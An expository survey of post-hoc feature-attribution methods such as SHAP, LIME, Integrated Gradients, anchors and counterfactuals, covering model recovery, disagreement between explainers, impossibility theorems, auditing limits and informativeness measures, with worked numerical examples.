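Han and colleagues base their proposed rule for choosing an explainer on this special case. If the model belongs to the surrogate class, the explainer should return the model itself under at least one setting of its noise. They call this *model recovery* and describe it as a sanity check.

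For a linear model with continuous features, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients pass because they return the model's weights. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. With $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 6), the first three give 3 and 1, while the other five give 3 and 6, so the top feature changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

The numbers 3 and 6 are the two terms that add up to the output of 9, so they are not a mistake. Smilkov and colleagues consider multiplying by the input reasonable if importance means contribution to the total score. But they note that if the image format codes black as 0, an explainer that multiplies by the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Han and colleagues note that a slight change to the loss would make the five explainers return the weights in this example. So for linear models, the rule mostly determines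 whether to report slopes or contributions.

It applies more strongly to explainers that only switch features on and off. Take $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$. The output is 0 whether the feature keeps its value or drops to 0, so LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion all assign it no influence, although the slope at the input is $-\pi$. Han and colleagues use functions like this to show that copies of the input with features switched on or off can fail to identify a model, even when the surrogate is a sum of sine curves. Changing the loss does not help, because the explainer never runs the model on anything between 0 and 1.

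For continuous features, they therefore recommend SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients, C-LIME, or modified versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. For binary features, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion. However, the copies give no information about a feature that is absent from the input, because multiplying 0 by 0 or 1 gives 0. For other discrete features, such as an applicant's number of previous loans, they consider none of the eight suitable and suggest designing a new explainer.

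Model recovery puts no bound on an explainer's error for a model outside the surrogate class, such as a deep network.

Han and colleagues ran three experiments on World Health Organization life expectancy data and home-equity credit applications. On each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and explained 100 randomly chosen predictions.

The first experiment compared seven explainers from a standard software library with versions built from the common objective. Matching versions gave very similar explanations, which supports the algebra. The second experiment used a linear regression model that predicts life expectancy. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients returned the model's weights, and the other five explainers returned the weights times the inputs, as the formulas require.

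In the third experiment, Han and colleagues changed the features that each explainer ranked lowest and measured how far the output moved, with less movement being better. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. A researcher can therefore determine which explainers do best by choosing the test. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues had the same weakness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such measures for tabular data, observes that having so many metrics leaves users unsure how to proceed.

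### How often explainers disagree

The framework was partly a response to *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), a study that Han and Lakkaraju also worked on. The study began with interviews of 25 data scientists from three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

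All but one of the interviewees thought it meaningless to compare the raw numbers from different explainers. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures, such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and used them to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient explainers on a set of news articles, a set of photographs and two tabular datasets. They increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed, or used far more than earlier work recommended, so random sampling is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement.

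One table had seven features and came from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this table, most of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On the news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the superpixels very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

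The objectives account for part of this pattern. On COMPAS, Vanilla Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, while explainers from different pairs disagreed strongly. This matches the division between explainers that report slopes and those that report contributions. On the news articles, however, Integrated Gradients agreed more with the other gradient explainers than with LIME or Kernel SHAP, which also report contributions, so the scale of the attributions is evidently only one source of disagreement.

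Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 other people who worked in industry or academia, and asked which one they would rely on. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the explainer's theory or publication date, and about another third were based on intuition about the features. In 23 per cent of cases, participants chose LIME or SHAP because the data were tabular. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb and five had no clear way to decide, and these 12 people make up the paper's widely seen figure of 86 per cent for arbitrary or missing methods. The other two would measure fidelity.

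Later work has tried to separate disagreements that indicate an error from those that follow from the definitions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a disagreement is informative only if the explainers share a value function, a baseline, a path and a distribution of altered inputs. Most comparisons in the literature would fail this condition, as would the comparison of Vanilla Gradients with SHAP in the product example. The paper's protocol starts by checking that the explainers explain the same output and use the same features.

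Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, traced disagreement between explainers that remove features to interactions between features and to the way explainers handle correlated features. They proved that if two explainers fill in missing features in the same way, any difference between their attributions is a weighted sum of interactions. In the product example, adding $x_1$ to the baseline changes nothing, removing it from the full input lowers the output by 2, and SHAP averages these two effects to 1. Without the interaction, all three numbers would be equal.

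Herbinger and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into regions where interactions matter less. If a model contains the term $3x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ is always 1 or −1, the average effect of $x_1$ over both cases is zero, which hides a strong influence. Within the region where $x_2=1$, the term is $3x_1$ and the explainers agree on it. The full explanation is longer because the user needs a separate one for each region, so the researchers try to keep the number of regions small.

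Explanations can also differ because the models do, and each may be right about its own model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets and found that 76.8 per cent of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features. In one example, sex was among the top three for a logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so a fairness audit would flag only the regression.

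*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement between explainers as a warning but cautions that they can agree and all be wrong. That caution also applies to the method in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement during training. They can use it to train a model on which explainers agree more, but cannot then cite that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

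## Testing whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients beat guessing

Explainers can agree and all be wrong, so a proper test has to compare an explanation with the model itself. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) replaced the question of whether an explanation is good with a yes/no question that a user wants answered. For example, someone who was refused a loan might ask whether a higher income would raise her score. The model's behaviour determines the correct answer, so researchers can check how often an attribution would lead her to it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the model, no way of reading SHAP or Integrated Gradients attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

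### From an attribution to a yes or no

Bilodeau and colleagues consider how a model's output changes near one input when a single feature $j$ varies. In the *recourse* task, the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. In the *spurious-feature* task, the user wants to know whether the output changes at all, for instance whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Both tasks need a radius $\delta$, which limits the feature to values between $x_j-\delta$ and $x_j+\delta$, because a model may respond to a £500 raise but not to a £5 one.

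"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats the user's decision as a hypothesis test. In the spurious-feature task, the null hypothesis is that the model is constant in the feature near the input, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. The test takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. For example, if the feature is a watermark, a simple test could return 1 when the watermark's attribution is above 0.1 in absolute value and 0 otherwise.

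Sensitivity and specificity measure how good a test is. *Sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, which here means detecting a model that uses the watermark. *Specificity* is the probability of not rejecting it when it is true, which here means not flagging a model that doesn't use the watermark. Since the user doesn't know which model she has, both are calculated for the least favourable model in the class.

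A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects at random 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two numbers add up to 1 whatever percentage she chooses, and this is what random guessing means in the theorem.

### Why the attribution leaves the answer open

The theorem covers every explainer that is complete and linear. Completeness, as before, means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. *Linearity* means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the same attribution as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients when averaged over a baseline distribution.

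For such a model, the two properties lead to the formula that Bordt and von Luxburg proved for SHAP, in which a feature's attribution is its own function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline. The formula doesn't include the slope at the input.

For example, a model might have one feature, an input of $x=1$ and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal chance. Three possible functions for this model all return 0 at $x=1$, but between 0.9 and 1.1 one is flat, one rises and one falls. All three get an attribution of $0-(-5)=5$ if they return −5 at both baseline values, and −5 if they return 5 there. Straight lines can join the part near the input to the values at the baseline, so none of the functions needs a complicated shape.

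In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input and adjust it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value they choose. The model class must be rich enough to contain the piecewise linear functions used in the proof. Neural networks with *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, meet this condition. The baseline must also sometimes fall outside the neighbourhood that the question covers, since otherwise there is nowhere to make the adjustment. This is true in most uses of SHAP, because the baseline is usually a sample of the whole population and the question concerns a small change for one person.

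Under these conditions, every test based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Suppose a flat function and a rising one have the same attribution for one feature and don't use any others, so that their full lists of attributions are also identical. The test then receives the same attributions for both models, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $r$ for each. Rejection is correct for the rising function and wrong for the flat one, so the test's sensitivity is at most $r$ and its specificity is at most $1-r$.

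Bilodeau and colleagues show that a ReLU network can rely on a feature for inputs close to the one being explained, even when Integrated Gradients gives that feature an attribution near zero. For example, a watermark can receive no attribution even though changing it slightly changes the classifier's output. This matters for audits because Sundararajan and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients for accounting for each feature's contribution, so an auditor may naturally take a near-zero attribution as evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

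### An attribution with the wrong sign

Even an ordinary smooth function can mislead a user who relies on the sign of the attribution. For $f(x)=x^2-x$ at $x=1$, with the same baseline of ±0.8, the output is 0. The outputs at the two baseline values are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give this number because both satisfy completeness and there is only one feature.

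But the slope at $x=1$ is $2x-1=1$. Raising the feature to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. Someone who took −0.64 as a reason to reduce the feature would make her result worse. The attribution is still correct as a comparison between her output and the baseline average, which is high mainly because the function is large at −0.8.

How often this happens depends on which models are likely. For functions $ax^2+bx$ with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, the slope at $x=1$ is $2a+b$ and the attribution is $0.36a+b$. The two have opposite signs for 28.5 per cent of the functions.

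The share of functions for which the attribution has the wrong sign also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the quadratic example is the single value 0.9, the attribution becomes $0.19a+0.1b$, which is nearly proportional to the slope, and its sign is wrong for fewer than 1 per cent of the functions. A baseline just below the input turns the attribution into an estimate of the slope.

A baseline just above the input reverses nearly every sign. The same happens in a linear model. If the coefficient is 3, the input is 1 and the baseline average is 5, the attribution is $3\times(1-5)=-12$, although raising the feature raises the output. Here the user can recover the coefficient by dividing the attribution by the difference between the input and the average. This works because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models for the same reason,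 because changing such a model far from the input also changes it nearby.

### Where the plain gradient succeeds

The gradient at the input is much simpler than SHAP, and we can use it to answer questions about the model's behavior close enough to that input. If a smooth model has a positive slope at the input, its output must rise with the feature throughout some interval around it. The theorem doesn't cover the gradient because the gradient isn't complete, and changes to the model far from the input don't affect it.

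In the example, the slope $2x-1$ is positive for all $x$ above 0.5. The gradient at $x=1$ therefore gives the right answer for any radius up to 0.5. With a radius of 1, the interval runs from 0 to 2. The output first falls and then rises over that interval, so a single slope can't describe it.

The radius within which the gradient is reliable depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone. A network's output might be constant within 0.001 of the input and rise steeply beyond that. Its gradient at the input would be zero, which is correct for a radius of 0.001 but wrong for 0.1. The gradient's advantage is therefore limited to users asking about very small changes, and loan applicants usually ask about larger ones.

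### Does the theorem matter for trained networks?

The theorem concerns the worst case. The inequality holds if one pair of models has the same attributions but different answers, even if the test is right for every other model in the class. Sensitivity and specificity defined this way therefore don't measure how often a test fails in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a partial answer by showing that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple model it gets wrong. Their construction produces such a pair for every possible attribution value, so trusting only large attributions doesn't solve the problem. A user may still be doing better than guessing, but she can't conclude that from the attribution alone. To rule out the misleading models, she needs to know something else about her own model.

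"Equally simple" refers to models built from a few straight pieces, which may be very steep. In the earlier construction, a function that goes from −5 at 0.8 to about 0 at 0.9 has a slope of about 50. Limiting the steepness makes some attributions informative. Suppose the slope always lies between −1 and 1, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. An attribution of 1 is then possible only if the function rises with slope 1 all the way from 0 to 1. But moderate attributions remain ambiguous. For example, an attribution of 0 fits both a function that is zero everywhere and one whose value falls from 0 to −0.1, stays there until $x=0.9$, and then rises with slope 1 through the input.

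Another objection is that training might produce networks for which the attributions work well. To test this on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on each dataset, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients for various features, and compared the conclusions with each network's actual behavior. Their two main examples are the recourse task on a table of wine measurements and the spurious-feature task on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

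On both the wine data and the photographs, the pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay close to the line for random guessing. The tests' accuracy was sometimes above 50 per cent, but only because one answer was more common than the other, and the tests had no advantage over always guessing the more common answer. For example, if 80 per cent of the features in a sample have no local effect, a user who always answers "no effect" is right 80 per cent of the time without looking at the attributions.

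These results are more relevant to practice than the theorem because nobody designed the networks to mislead.

Results for language models are more mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. SHAP's ranking of the features disagreed with their ranking by measured causal effect. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 at recovering the signal from inserted sentiment. For deletions it scored only 0.520 and 0.509, although a separate readout registered the deletion correctly in 77 per cent of cases.

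The study suggests that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. It also found that attributions computed for individual inputs kept an advantage over global ones in predicting the direction of an effect, but had none in predicting its importance once the comparison accounted for which features were active. So SHAP can provide information about a trained network, but how much depends on the question. The evidence comes from one model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task.

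Another objection is that the tests consider only one feature at a time. An applicant who takes a better job may change her income, job tenure and savings together, and the combined effect need not follow from the three separate effects. The tests don't measure such combined effects, but this doesn't help SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because changing a single feature is a special case of changing several, with the others held fixed. A method that fails on this special case therefore has no guarantee for the general one.

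### Zeros across a whole dataset

Attributions can mislead even when they are combined over many inputs. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and discard features with a small average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can discard a feature the function depends on, even if the average is exactly zero. The counterexample, found with a linear program, is a function on a ring of data points that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point.

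Four points are enough to reproduce the effect. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each with probability one quarter, and let the model be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\,(1-4x_2^2).$$

On every real input, the output equals $x_1$. At (1, 0), if we fix $x_1=1$ first and draw $x_2$ from the population, the output is 1 half the time and −3 the other half. That averages to −1, and the overall average is 0, so $x_1$ adds −1. If we fix $x_2=0$ first, $x_2$ adds nothing and $x_1$ then adds 1. The two contributions of $x_1$ average to 0. The same happens at the other three points, so SHAP attributes the output entirely to $x_2$, although the output always equals $x_1$.

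The −3 comes from (1, 1) and (1, −1), which never occur in the data. Critics had faulted the interventional value function for using such points, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a way to make them useful. They compute and average the SHAP values over the *extended distribution*, in which each feature varies independently over its usual values. In the example, this adds the point (1, 1), where $x_1$ has a SHAP value of −2, so the average is no longer zero.

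They proved that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of this extended set if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature anywhere in it. They also proved that if the average is small, dropping the feature has little effect on the prediction. A similar result holds for Kernel SHAP, regardless of how well it approximates the exact values. In practice, a user only has to shuffle each column of the data table independently before running the software.

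This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns a user who sees the attributions at one input and asks how the model behaves near it. Here the user sees attributions at many inputs and asks whether the feature matters anywhere. The positive result also has a limit, because a clearly non-zero average doesn't show that a feature is needed. If two columns are identical and the model reads only the first, the first gets such an average, although on real data the second could replace it.

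### Asking the model directly

To score the explainers, Bilodeau and colleagues had to find out how each network behaved near the input. Anyone who can do that no longer needs the attribution. Their proposed alternative is to make the question precise, then run the model on altered inputs and check its outputs.

For the spurious-feature task, the user draws $n$ random values of the feature from the neighbourhood, keeps all other features fixed, and concludes that the feature matters if any output differs from the original. If the feature has no effect in the neighbourhood, no output will differ, so the specificity is exactly 1.

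The sensitivity depends on how quickly the output can change. Suppose it changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and somewhere in the neighbourhood it differs from the original by $\varepsilon$. It must then still differ at every point less than $\varepsilon/L$ away on either side, a stretch of length $2\varepsilon/L$. If the neighbourhood has total width $w$ and contains the whole stretch, each query has at least a $2\varepsilon/(Lw)$ chance of landing in it, and

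$$\text{sensitivity}\ge 1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{Lw}\right)^{n}.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result of this form. Suppose a loan model's score can change by at most 0.1 per £1,000 of income, and a user wants to detect any effect of 0.05 or more within a range £10,000 wide. The effect is then detectable over a stretch of incomes £1,000 long. If the whole stretch lies inside the range, each query has at least a one in ten chance of finding it, and 44 queries give a sensitivity of 99 per cent. If the effect is largest at the edge of the range, only half of the stretch lies inside, and she needs 90 queries.

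This guarantee assumes a limit $L$ on steepness, which the impossibility theorem doesn't. The comparison is still fair, because the two functions with an attribution of 0 described earlier both have slopes between −1 and 1. Even with that limit, the attribution can't distinguish them, but a few dozen queries near the input can. Finding $L$ is harder. For a large network, a provable limit may be so high that the formula requires an impractical number of queries. A decision tree has no such limit because its output jumps.

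The computation needed also rises quickly with the number of features that may change together. If the values that reveal an effect fill a tenth of each feature's range, a random query has a one in ten chance of hitting them for one feature, one in a hundred for two, and one in ten billion for ten. For questions about a single feature, the method needs little computation, often less than SHAP. It is impractical for an image whose thousands of pixels may all change together, unless the question is narrowed.

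*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) develops direct querying for loan refusals. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and they typically cite the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. Cheon and colleagues instead compute a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to one feature that would get the loan approved.

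In one example, a model refuses credit to a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

They also compared the two kinds of explanation for a person whom an XGBoost model had refused. The four features with the largest SHAP values included age and credit utilisation. None of the four could have led to an approval, because some were impossible to change and no allowed change to the others would have helped. The only features that could change the decision on their own were monthly income and whether the person had multiple credit lines.

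To compute the scores, someone has to specify which changes are possible. Age can't go down, a count of late payments must be a whole number, and a longer account history means the applicant is also older. The scores are only as realistic as these rules. If every feature scores zero, either nothing the applicant does will change the decision or she must change several features at once. Cheon and colleagues illustrate the first case with a model that refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. Such an applicant could read reasons for the refusal in a list of SHAP values without learning that she can do nothing to change it.

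## Definitions that apply to every format of explanation

The guessing theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only attributions that are complete and linear, so it leaves out anchors, counterfactuals and plain gradients. A definition can cover all of these if it is based on what an explanation, whatever its format, implies about the model's output on other inputs. An anchor implies that most inputs satisfying its rule get the same output. A gradient suggests how the output changes near the original input, and a counterfactual gives the output for one other input. One can compare any of these implications with the model's actual outputs.

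### Same explanation, same prediction

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) splits fidelity into two properties. *Consistency* means that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. *Sufficiency* means that if the explanation of one input also holds for another, the second input gets the same prediction, even if the explainer gave it a different explanation.

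Their example is a classifier that names the landscape in a photograph and explains "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Suppose 50 photographs contain a zebra. The model labels 40 of them "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". It labels the other 10 "zoo" and gives the explanation "contains a fence". All the photographs with the zebra explanation have the same label, so that explanation's consistency is 1. But only 40 of the 50 photographs that contain a zebra have that label, so its sufficiency is 0.8.

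With $e(x)$ for the explanation of $x$ and $x'$ for a random input from the population, the two measures are

$$m^c(x)=\mathbb{P}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr),\qquad m^s(x)=\mathbb{P}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ holds for }x'\bigr).$$

Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the whole explainer. This score depends on the population of inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser, where an explanation can ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

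For an anchor, sufficiency is the same as precision. For a surrogate decision tree, where the explanation is the path to a leaf, consistency and sufficiency are equal. If 90 per cent of the inputs in a leaf get one label and 10 per cent get another, two random inputs from that leaf have the same label with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$.

Sufficiency is hard to define for LIME, SHAP and gradients because a list of weights doesn't specify which inputs it applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore consider only their consistency. Completeness makes SHAP perfectly consistent, since two inputs with the same SHAP values must have the same output. LIME is not perfectly consistent, because it can give the same explanation to inputs with different labels. Gradients aren't either, since a model such as $f(x)=3x$ has a gradient of 3 at every input although its output varies.

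SHAP's perfect consistency means only that a reader could use the explanation to work out the output, which she already knew. An explainer that returned each applicant's reference number would also be perfectly consistent, since no two applicants share one.

Dasgupta and colleagues provide estimators for both measures and show that the amount of data needed depends on how many inputs share an explanation. One simple way to estimate consistency is to draw an input, keep drawing until another input has the same explanation, and record whether the two predictions agree. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 such pairs are enough to estimate the average consistency to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. An explanation with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ further draws on average to recur, so the average wait, weighted by each explanation's probability, is $k$ draws, where $k$ is the number of different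 explanations. For a tree with 20 leaves, the test takes about 15,500 draws. If the explanation is a choice of 3 features out of 50, there are 19,600 possible explanations, and the test could take more than 14 million draws.

Reusing the draws would reduce these numbers, but only to a point. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and exactly two of them share each explanation. The consistency is 1 if the two always get the same prediction and 0.5 if they never do, because $x'$ is the same input as $x$ half the time. A sample of 100 inputs has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing at least one complete pair, so it can rarely distinguish the two cases. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that verification is impossible if the explanations do not group inputs at all. Weights with several decimal places seldom repeat, so a test that relies on identical explanations is of little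 use for most LIME or SHAP output.

### What an outside auditor can check

Checking nearby inputs avoids the need for identical explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who doesn't trust the provider of the explanations. The provider might be a company that screens job applications with a model and wants to appear fair. Providers can manipulate explanations, so the auditor wants to compare them with the model's decisions. She receives a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each, but she can't run the model on inputs she chooses.

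An explanation of $x$ can be defined as a pair $(R_x,g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that is meant to imitate the model there. For an anchor, the region contains every input that satisfies the rule, and $g_x$ returns the same label throughout. For a gradient, the region is a small ball and $g_x$ is a linear classifier. LIME can be read in a similar way. SHAP does not fit this definition, because it is unclear which region or classifier its values would correspond to.

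The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of its region where $g_x$ and the model disagree:

$$L(x)=\mathbb{P}\bigl(g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr).$$

The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$ and tries to estimate the *explainability loss*, the share of applicants whose explanation has a local loss above $\gamma$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to the average local loss because an average can hide a few terrible explanations. Suppose each of one company's explanations is wrong on 20 per cent of its region, while another company's are completely wrong for 20 per cent of applicants and perfect for everyone else. The average loss is 0.2 for both. With $\gamma=0.5$, the explainability loss is 0 for the first company and 0.2 for the second.

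To tell the two companies apart, the auditor has to find several other applicants inside the same region. If she finds only one other applicant in each, she sees disagreement in about 20 per cent of her checks at either company. When a random applicant falls in a region with probability $\lambda$, she needs a sample of about

$$n\approx\frac{m}{\lambda}$$

to find $m$ others there. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower bound on the sample that any auditor needs, and it grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$ when she wants an accurate answer. They also prove an upper bound, which shows that an audit is feasible when the regions are reasonably large.

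With many features, $\lambda$ can be tiny even for a region that seems large. Suppose the features are independent and evenly spread, and the region covers half the range of each. Then $\lambda=2^{-d}$ for $d$ features. To find 20 other applicants in the region, the auditor needs a sample of about 640 people if there are 5 features, 20,000 if there are 10, and 21 million if there are 20. With 50 features she would need about $2\times10^{16}$, far more than the number of people alive. Even if the region covers 90 per cent of each range, it contains only about 1 applicant in 38,000 when there are 100 features.

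Groups of users could audit some anchors in this way, although Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that they can never audit explanations like this, even if a campaigning organisation coordinates them. A rule that restricts only three features, each to half its range, covers an eighth of the population however many other features there are, and a few hundred applicants would be enough to test it. Real features are also correlated, so people cluster together and a region may contain more of them than calculated. The conclusion is more convincing for gradients and LIME, whose regions restrict every feature.

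Changing the size of the regions doesn't solve the provider's problem. A region that contains only $x$ is as useless as an anchor that fits a single input, while a very large region requires a simple rule to replace the whole model.

An auditor with more access, who can run the model on inputs she chooses, could measure a region's local loss to within 0.05 by generating 738 inputs inside it, however small $\lambda$ is. She would still have to make the generated applicants realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore suggest appointing a third-party auditor with greater access to the model. They add that a low explainability loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the model inside its region and still mislead in some other way. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022)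 had already argued on legal, philosophical and technical grounds against relying on such explanations when the provider and the recipient have conflicting interests.

### Counting what the explanation rules out

An honest provider can also give a worthless explanation. For example, "The model refused the loan because its output was 'refuse'" is perfectly consistent, and Günther and colleagues point out that it also satisfies many other published criteria for a good explanation, including faithfulness. Their definition, in a paper since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, is based on what the reader learns about the model beyond the output, so it excludes this explanation.

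The reader of an explanation knows the model class $\mathcal{F}$ and the model's output at $x_0$. The set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains every function in the class that gives this output. Its subset $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains the functions for which the explanation would also be valid. An explanation is *informative* if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ has a lower *Rademacher complexity* than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.

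Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can match random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, toss a coin to give each a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and pick the function in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average score over many repetitions:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\;\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i).$$

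If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A single function has a complexity of 0, because a coin-flip label is as likely to have the opposite sign to the function's output as the same sign. A set of two functions, one that always returns 1 and one that always returns −1, has a complexity of 0.5 when $n=2$. Half the time the two labels are equal and one of the functions matches both, for a score of 1. The other half they differ and both functions score 0, so the average best score is 0.5.

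A linear model shows how an explanation lowers the complexity. Suppose the model has one feature, outputs 0 at $x_0=0$, and has a slope between −1 and 1. A single random input is either −1 or 1, and a coin flip determines its label. Before seeing an explanation, the reader can find a slope that matches either label, so the complexity is 1. If the explanation gives the gradient, only one function is possible, and the complexity falls to 0.

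An explanation must rule out more than a few functions to be informative. A decision tree is flat everywhere except at its splits, so its gradient at a typical input is zero. If the class contains all trees of depth 3, a zero gradient at $x_0$ excludes only those with a split running exactly through $x_0$. The remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full class can, so the explanation is uninformative.

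### How curvature limits a gradient

For smooth models, the value of a gradient depends on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose the slope of a function of one feature changes by at most $L$ per unit, so that $L$ limits the curvature here and not the steepness. At a distance $s$ from $x_0$, the slope differs from the reported one by at most $Ls$. Adding up these differences over a distance $r$ gives the largest possible error of a straight-line prediction:

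$$\bigl|f(x_0+r)-f(x_0)-f'(x_0)\,r\bigr|\;\le\;\int_0^r Ls\,ds\;=\;\frac{L\,r^2}{2}.$$

With $L=2$, the prediction at $r=0.1$ is wrong by at most 0.01. With $L=200$, it may be wrong by as much as 1, the entire range of a probability. Keeping the error to 0.01 would then require staying within 0.01 of the input.

Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative if the functions' curvature is not limited. None of the random inputs in the definition coincides exactly with $x_0$. One can therefore take the differentiable function that best fits the random labels and change it only between $x_0$ and the nearest random input, so that it has the reported gradient at $x_0$ but keeps its value at every random input. The functions that remain possible after the explanation thus fit random labels as well as those that were possible before it. The same result holds for polynomials of any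 degree.

If both the steepness and the curvature have fixed limits, the gradient at $x_0$ is informative for every function in the class. Polynomials with a limited degree and limited coefficients meet this condition. A limit on steepness alone doesn't help, because the slope can still change abruptly just beside $x_0$.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues prove similar pairs of results for other explainers. The table lists the main ones. The proofs assume unlimited data and computing power, so errors in estimating the explanations do not affect the results.

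| Explanation | Uninformative when the model may be | Informative when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Steepness and curvature have fixed limits |
| SHAP values, interventional | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a fixed limit |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a fixed limit |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | The rule covers some share of the population, even for trees of any depth |
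| Counterfactual, any input with the other outcome | A tree of any depth or any differentiable function | The depth has a fixed limit, or the steepness does and the provider reports the new score |
| Counterfactual, the nearest such input | – | Always, for trees of any depth and all differentiable functions |

The result for SHAP holds even though SHAP values, unlike gradients, depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. Apart from the average output, they depend only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. When features are continuous, a random input almost never shares one. A deep tree can put each random input in a leaf too small to contain any input that shares a value with $x_0$, give that leaf whatever label is required, and still produce the reported SHAP values.

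This argument also applies to additive models whose terms are deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each term exactly at $x_0$. The income term can be 0.2 at £50,000 and any other value at £50,001. The SHAP value for income is therefore correct for this applicant but gives no information about an applicant who earns £1 more.

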